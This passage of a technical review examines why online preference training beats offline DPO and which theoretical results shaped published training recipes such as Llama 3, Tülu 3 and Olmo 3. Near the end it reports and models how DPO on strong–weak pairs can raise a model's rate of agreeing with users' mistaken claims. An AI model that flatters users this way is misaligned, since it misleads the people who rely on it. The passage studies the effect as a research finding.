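To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for every policy. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, with one extra linear layer, and was trained on the same human comparisons. For online DPO, the starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest became the new training pair. A version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR 2026 gives the win rates against human summaries, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

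| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The runs in the second and fourth rows used the same number of gradient steps. Online DPO won by about 6 points at both sizes without additional human judgements. This contradicts the equivalence theorem's prediction, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail here.

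However, the comparison changes two things about the data, because the online pairs come from the policy itself and are also the extremes of 25 samples. Being extremes, the two responses probably differ more in quality than those in an ordinary pair. This "online" method also collects its samples once, before training, whereas PPO keeps sampling as the policy changes.

### Five incomplete explanations

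The simplest explanation for the gap is that a policy learns more from its own samples. Tang and colleagues reached this conclusion after finding that the order of the online data mattered. Swamy and colleagues object that this explanation doesn't identify a mechanism, because the labels on those samples contain no new information. *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the training paths by checking whether each update made the final model's answers more likely. DPO's updates did so throughout training, while PPO's were mostly unrelated to those answers and sometimes made them less likely. PPO's target thus moves as the policy explores, but this doesn't explain why the final policy should be better.

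Offline methods may also do worse because they fail to control the policy's distance from the reference, which Song and colleagues connect to coverage. But adding an online KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, did not fully close the gap with online RLHF. Swamy and colleagues also point to SimPO, an offline method that performs well without a reference policy, and to tasks where online methods win even though staying near the reference hardly matters. Their remaining argument, that their online and offline runs differed despite using the same regulariser, is weaker because coverage theory predicts this difference. The same loss constrains the policy's responses less when the data doesn't include them.

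Online training might instead make optimisation easier. Redundant data can speed up a search, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original clues determine the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The extra prompts added little, but the first batch of online samples might already have provided most of the computational benefit.

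Reward models may also make better use of varied data than policies do. In a maze, a few successful routes may be enough to teach a reward model to recognise success, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons, which involved responses from many systems, with pairs from the fine-tuned model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. The gap should have shrunk if varied data were the reason for it, but it did not.

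| Training on the narrower data | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 56.8% |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 58.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 65.2% |

They emphasise the last row, where online training still adds 8.4 points to offline DPO. But when training started from the fine-tuned model, the advantage of online training fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from offline pairs that didn't resemble the policy's own responses. The change of labeller complicates this reading, since GPT-4o was also the judge.

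Finally, reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar responses, and the evidence favours this explanation. On held-out human comparisons, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than a policy used as a reward model, and adding DPO's reference policy lowered accuracy further. The three ranked in the same order at picking the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues accept this pattern but consider the explanation incomplete, because it does not explain why the ordinary reward model was more accurate even on familiar kinds of response, when all three models had the same starting point and data.

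### The generation–verification gap

One proposed reason reinforcement learning can beat DPO is that checking a response can be much simpler than producing one. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors from 8,633 takes a search. For such tasks, the argument goes, a reward model has a simpler function to learn than a policy does. Reinforcement learning then computes a good policy for that simple reward. This two-stage method therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search all policies in its class.

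Swamy and colleagues prove that if the policy class contains the optimal policies for these simple rewards, two-stage training gives the same result as fitting the comparisons over those policies alone. Restricting the search this way would require fewer comparisons, because in standard learning bounds the number of examples needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates. If describing a simple reward took 100 bits and describing a policy took 10,000, learning the policy would take about 100 times as many comparisons.

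This counting argument doesn't apply directly when the reward model is as large as the policy, because the reward model can then express just as many functions. The hypothesis must also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they could represent complicated ones. Research on deep learning gives several reasons to expect this but hasn't proved it for reward models. The sparse-reward theorem of Shi and colleagues covers a special case in which an explicit penalty favours simple rewards.

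The hypothesis also explains why treating the policy as a reward model doesn't remove the difficulty for DPO. The policy still has to learn token probabilities that account for the rest of the response, which is the harder target described in the previous section.

In support of the premise, reward models with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. Making the policy larger, however, improved the summaries. Verifying summaries therefore seems to need a smaller network than generating them, although network size is only a rough measure of task complexity.

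If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when generation is no harder than verification. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human summary that the model wasn't given. A perfect verifier for ROUGE-L would need that human summary, and a model that had it could copy it.

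| Training, 1.4 billion parameters | Two-word summaries, win rate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 21.9% | 0.354 |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 23.2% | 0.352 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | – | 0.358 |

Online training made little or no difference in either task, as predicted. But other explanations also fit these results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a dataset covers them better. And since the reward model isn't given the human summary that determines ROUGE-L, it may be too inaccurate to improve any policy.

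If the benefit of reinforcement learning is statistical, the gap between it and DPO should close with enough preference comparisons. Swamy and colleagues also tested this prediction by training on different fractions of the dataset, and found a roughly constant gap. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for DPO to catch up. This is possible, but the prediction remains unconfirmed.

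Because the experiments use DPO as the only optimiser, they show that an online advantage can appear without PPO, but not how much PPO adds or loses. DPO learns only from which response won each pair, so the experiments don't test the use of reward sizes, a critic's value estimates for individual tokens or continuous sampling. The main task was also writing short summaries, where planning ahead matters less than in a long proof or program. Swamy and colleagues expect larger gaps in longer tasks, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents. The CodeContests results fit this expectation, but PPO there had access to the true reward.

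### Telling the explanations apart

Coverage, misspecification and the generation–verification gap could all contribute to the online advantage. They predict different things when the training conditions change.

| Change to the experiment | If coverage causes the gap | If a misspecified policy class causes it | If the generation–verification gap causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more comparisons from a distribution that includes every response | Shrinks | Remains | Shrinks |
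| A policy class that contains the optimal policy | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| A reward that is just as simple but needs no planning | Remains | Shrinks if the new optimum is easier to represent | Disappears |
| Very short responses | Shrinks | Probably shrinks | Disappears |

The last row shows why the two-word experiment can't settle the matter. The shuffled-data experiment of Tang and colleagues doesn't rule out coverage as an explanation either. It shows that a wider range of responses is not enough by itself, but the saved data covered the online policy's responses, and an offline policy may move towards different ones. They also found that the gap narrowed only slowly as policies got larger, which is some evidence against limited network size as the main cause.

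A better test would follow the third row and compare two rewards in a small artificial language. The reference policy would pick each token independently, so that researchers could calculate the optimal policy exactly. The first reward scores each token separately. The optimal policy then multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales, which makes generation about as simple as verification. The second reward depends on how the tokens fit together, as with the two factors of 8,633, so the policy has to account for later tokens when it chooses early ones.

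Researchers could choose the two rewards so that both optimal policies have similar probability ratios to the reference, and keep the response length and number of comparisons the same. They should also check that the policy network can imitate samples from each exact optimal policy, which would make misspecification an unlikely cause. If coverage explains the advantage of online training, that advantage should then be similar under both rewards. If the generation–verification gap explains it, online training should do better only under the reward that requires planning.

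## Which theoretical results changed how models are trained?

DPO came from a short algebraic derivation and became a standard way to train open models. Later theorems have had much less visible effect on training. Some support practices that developers had already adopted, and others led to algorithms that developers have mostly ignored.

### A test of influence

If a method appears in both a theory paper and a training recipe, the recipe's developers may have got it from somewhere else. But they often explain their choices in their reports, so we can sort the results into four grades.

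| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Credited | A published recipe uses the method, and its developers credit the theory |
| Parallel | A published recipe makes a change that theory also recommends, but its developers credit experiments |
| Available | A software library includes the method, but no major published recipe uses it |
| No trace | Neither a major recipe nor a widely used library includes the method |

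If a theoretical result doesn't appear in public training recipes, that is only weak evidence that developers ignored it. The companies with the strongest models disclose little about how they train them, and they may use methods that no public recipe mentions. Citations can also mislead, since developers can choose a method for one reason and cite a paper for another.

### What the published recipes use

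Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, annotators compared responses from two different models and marked how strongly they preferred one. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far, but ran DPO only on the newest batches, which kept the pairs close to the current policy. It discarded pairs whose responses were similar in quality. Meta chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less compute and gave better results. It also added a supervised loss on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep the probability of those responses from falling. The report cites two papers from earlier in 2024 for this added loss, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Pal and colleagues.

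The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, explains its choices in more detail in *Tulu 3* (2024). GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt, and the highest-rated response became the preferred one. Some pairs included a response from the model that was about to be trained, because an experiment had shown that this raised average scores. The preference loss was a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

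−E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − (β/|y_l|) log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

Here |y| is the length of response y. The team set β to 5, which is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token one. The derivation of DPO uses a single β for every response, so it doesn't cover this loss. No theorem in the earlier sections gives a reason to use it either. The team credits the SimPO paper with finding settings that made length normalisation work, and says it decided to use length normalisation because of its own comparison.

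Other researchers then copied the settings. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) both use the length-normalised loss on the Tülu team's recommendation. *When Data is the Algorithm* sets β = 5 for seven of its eight models.

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, with supervised fine-tuning and then anchored preference optimization (APO), according to its *SmolLM3 3B*. DPO fits only the gap between two implicit rewards, whereas the version of APO used here separately pushes the preferred response's reward up and the rejected one's down. Weights & Biases, which makes machine-learning tools, describes APO as more stable than DPO and reports that the training pairs did not come from SmolLM3 itself. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports a gain of 15 to 20 percentage points on instruction-following tests.

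The most fully documented of these recipes is *Olmo 3* (2025), also from the Allen Institute. Its developers found that further fine-tuning on reasoning responses from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made their own model worse. The same responses helped when the developers paired each one with a response from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO. They credit this approach to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which argues that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response.

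*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data for Olmo's non-reasoning model consisted of 125,000 of these strong–weak pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT and 10,000 longer conversations. At first, the judged pairs brought no improvement. With a better judge and better models writing the responses, the average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for an older dataset. The developers suspected that both responses in most pairs were now too good. Including weak models for every prompt and always rejecting the worst response raised the score to 57.4. Strong–weak pairs alone gave 57.6, and both kinds together gave 60.4.

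| Model | Preference loss | Source of the pairs | Reinforcement learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DPO with a supervised term | People comparing responses from recent models | None |
| Tülu 3 | Length-normalised DPO | GPT-4o ratings, with some responses from the model itself | PPO with automatically checked answers |
| SmolLM3 | APO | Other models' responses | None |
| Olmo 3 | Length-normalised DPO | Strong–weak pairs and GPT-judged pairs | Mostly automatically checked answers |

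Lambert describes two more recipes from late 2025. Liquid AI's LFM2 used length-normalised DPO on partly online data, followed by reinforcement learning with checked answers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a loss that classifies each response as good or bad. Olmo's recipe was still a standard reference point in October 2026, when *GAW-PO* (2026) used it for all its baselines.

### What the software offers

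Many developers outside the largest companies train with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library. Its *DPO Trainer* page lists 15 losses, including IPO, APO, length-normalised DPO and a supervised term that users can add to any of the others. One option, SPPO, approximates a Nash equilibrium through repeated rounds of training. Another corrects the DPO loss for a known rate of flipped labels. HyPO and AuxDPO are not among the listed losses. The library also lets users replace the reverse KL penalty with several other divergences, but not with χPO's mixture of chi-squared and KL.

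TRL has separate trainers for XPO and Nash-MD, two of the online methods with theoretical guarantees. It labels the trainer described in Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer* as experimental, and the index of Hugging Face's *TRL* gives the Nash-MD trainer the same label. GRPO and RLOO, two reinforcement-learning methods that need no critic, are not labeled experimental. The Nash-MD example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* trains a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

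### Grading the results

| Theoretical result | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's derivation | Credited | Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use DPO and cite the original paper |
| Pairs from the model's own samples | Parallel | The Tülu team credits its own experiment |
| Supervised loss term | Parallel | Llama 3 uses it but doesn't cite the theory of pessimism |
| Azar and colleagues' analysis of overfitting | Parallel | The Olmo team found that longer training hurt, and cites the analysis as consistent |
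| IPO's loss | Available | Included in TRL |
| Nash learning | Available | Experimental trainer in TRL, plus SPPO |
| XPO | Available | Experimental trainer in TRL |
| χPO and other explicit pessimism | No trace | |
| HyPO | No trace | |
| AuxDPO | No trace | |

DPO's derivation is the only theoretical result that clearly came before a change in training and caused it. Developers were already sampling pairs from the model itself before the theorems about coverage. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT in 2022, for example, came from OpenAI's own supervised models. Tülu's version of this sampling is also weaker than the one theorists usually assume, because only one of the two responses in each pair comes from the model.

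The supervised term has a closer link to theory. Liu, Lu and colleagues derived it from pessimism in May 2024, two months before the Llama 3 report, but Meta cites earlier papers. In one of these, Pal and colleagues showed with a short calculation that the DPO loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. So some theory did reach Llama 3, although it was a simple observation about the loss rather than a guarantee about the trained policy. Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement and explained it more fully in October 2024, after the Llama 3 report.

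Azar and colleagues' work had only a limited influence on how the Olmo team trained its models. The team found that scores on two benchmarks stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on a mathematics test kept rising, so it treated the amount of data as a setting to tune. Its report describes this as consistent with theoretical results on early stopping, and cites Azar and colleagues and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The team did not adopt IPO, the loss that Azar and colleagues proposed to address overfitting.

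Methods with co-authors in industry have not always been adopted. DPO came from Stanford University, while IPO and Nash learning came from Google DeepMind, and XPO and χPO had co-authors at Microsoft Research. None of the last four appears in the recipes above, although Google or Microsoft may use them without saying so. Adoption may depend more on whether the same people work on both the method and the recipe. Hamish Ivison, for example, worked on Tülu 3, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* and the comparison of DPO with PPO described in the previous section.

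### Why developers passed over most of the algorithms

Developers can't apply some of the theory, because nobody can measure the coverage constants for a language model and the general method for pessimism is intractable. Instead, they choose how much data to use by trying several amounts. The Olmo team tested different learning rates and dataset sizes, compared benchmark scores, and then talked to the candidate models.

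χPO requires changing one line of code, so these obstacles don't explain why it has been ignored. A more likely reason is that its measured advantage is small compared with the effect of ordinary tuning. An early experiment in *Tulu 3*, in which all the runs used the same preference dataset, shows how large that effect can be.

| Training | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 55.7 |
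| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The six runs of length-normalised DPO differ by up to 10.5 points, while the best results for DPO, PPO and length-normalised DPO are within 2.1 points. Training for one epoch instead of three, with the other settings fixed, added 3.9 points. The winning method also had the most attempts, so the table doesn't establish that its loss is the best. At DPO's standard settings, χPO's advantage on summarisation was 0.7 points and not statistically significant.

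Evaluation adds more noise. The Olmo team ran its benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.2 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but 1.2 on AlpacaEval. The difference between two single AlpacaEval results therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.8, even without variation between training runs. HyPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 2.3 points, and CPO's was 1.5. The original tests used other models and may have been less noisy, but a developer has little reason to rebuild a training pipeline for a gain of that size.

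The evidence also comes from small models, with 1 billion parameters for χPO and at most 8 billion for HyPO, while Llama 3's largest version has 405 billion. A method that works at a small scale may well work at a larger one, but testing it at that scale costs money.

Developers need settings as well as a formula. *GAW-PO* notes that the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models, so it sets IPO's coefficient to 0.1, the same as DPO's. The two coefficients have different effects, because IPO's fixes a finite target for each pair, so a comparison like this one may understate how well IPO could perform when well tuned. SimPO comes with recommended settings, but in the same experiments the model learned nothing until the researchers doubled the learning rate.

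Online methods also take more compute and memory. In the Tülu team's comparison, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about four hours on one, for similar scores. DPO can also compute the reference policy's probabilities once, before training, and then remove that model from memory. HyPO can't do this for its KL term, which uses the reference probabilities of responses the policy generates during training.

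For these reasons, I expect developers to spend their effort on data. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data and the base model.

 The Olmo team's experiments support this view, since changing the pairs raised the average score by almost five points over the older dataset.

### Rewards checked by programs

Since late 2024, developers have also shifted effort towards tasks where a program can check the answer. The Tülu team named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check that gives a response a reward of 10 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Adding a reward model's scores to the check's made results noisier, so the team left them out.

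This stage raised the average score of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model only slightly, from 64.4 to 64.8. It had a much larger effect on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct.

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preferred answers in chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

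Much of the theory in earlier sections does not apply when a program supplies the reward, because there are no annotators to disagree, no Bradley–Terry model to violate and no reward to identify from comparisons. The exact optimum is also simple. With a reward of 10 and β = 0.05, the values for Tülu's 8-billion-parameter model, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(200), so it is practically the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the KL divergence at this optimum is only log 10, about 2.3.

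Real training doesn't follow that ideal. The Tülu team found that average benchmark scores usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The Olmo team dropped the KL penalty and reported no such over-optimisation, perhaps because it mixed several kinds of task. Without the penalty, the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies, and any policy that always earns the top reward is optimal.

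Coverage, meaning how often the model produces a correct answer, still matters. Olmo's algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If the responses are all right or all wrong, the group provides no gradient. With groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time when the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and less than 1% of the time when it succeeds on half. The analysis of response coverage by Huang, Jiang and colleagues directly addresses this situation.

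This stage still uses preferences. About 20% of the prompts for Olmo's reasoning model, and 29% for its non-reasoning model, were general chat, where another language model scored each response from 0 to 1. Absolute scores avoid some problems of pairwise comparisons, but they reflect one judge's opinion and don't show any disagreement among people. DPO also remained useful as preparation, since reinforcement learning generally worked better when it started from the DPO model than from the supervised one.

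### Theory as a guide to data and diagnosis

Theory can help a developer choose data or understand a failure without supplying a new loss. This may be its main use, and counting the algorithms in training recipes may miss it. One such failure is likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less likely during training. TRL records the average implicit reward of these responses as training runs. If it falls below zero, they are on average less likely than under the reference policy, and the developer can investigate before the run ends.

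Strong–weak pairs offer a more detailed example. By the result of Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model holds for such pairs, with the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities as the score. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, ordinary DPO gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × (p_strong(y|x) / p_weak(y|x))^(1/β)

DPO therefore amplifies whatever distinguishes the strong model from the weak one, whether or not it is desirable. Suppose the strong model agrees with a user's mistaken claim 30% of the time, the weak model and the reference policy do so 15% of the time, and the models otherwise behave alike. At β = 1, the trained policy agrees 30% of the time. At β = 0.5, it agrees 51% of the time, more often than either model that supplied the data.

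Something similar seems to have happened in Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on strong–weak pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on GPT-judged pairs alone. The formula doesn't prove that this was the mechanism, because Olmo used the length-normalised loss and the effect had to spread from neutral prompts to others. But it does suggest that measuring how the strong and weak models differ in behaviours such as agreement, before using them to write the pairs, would be a simple precaution.

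The Olmo team took such a precaution with length, keeping only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens, because larger models tend to write longer answers. The team was responding to a bias it had observed rather than to a theorem, and Pukdee and colleagues published their result only in 2026.

Theory might also help to predict when strong–weak pairs will fail. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested single pairs of generating models on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and changes in the average benchmark score ranged from −3.0% to +1.6%. A difference in overall quality evidently does not guarantee an improvement. The formula above suggests checking whether the developer wants the responses that the strong model is more likely than the weak one to produce.
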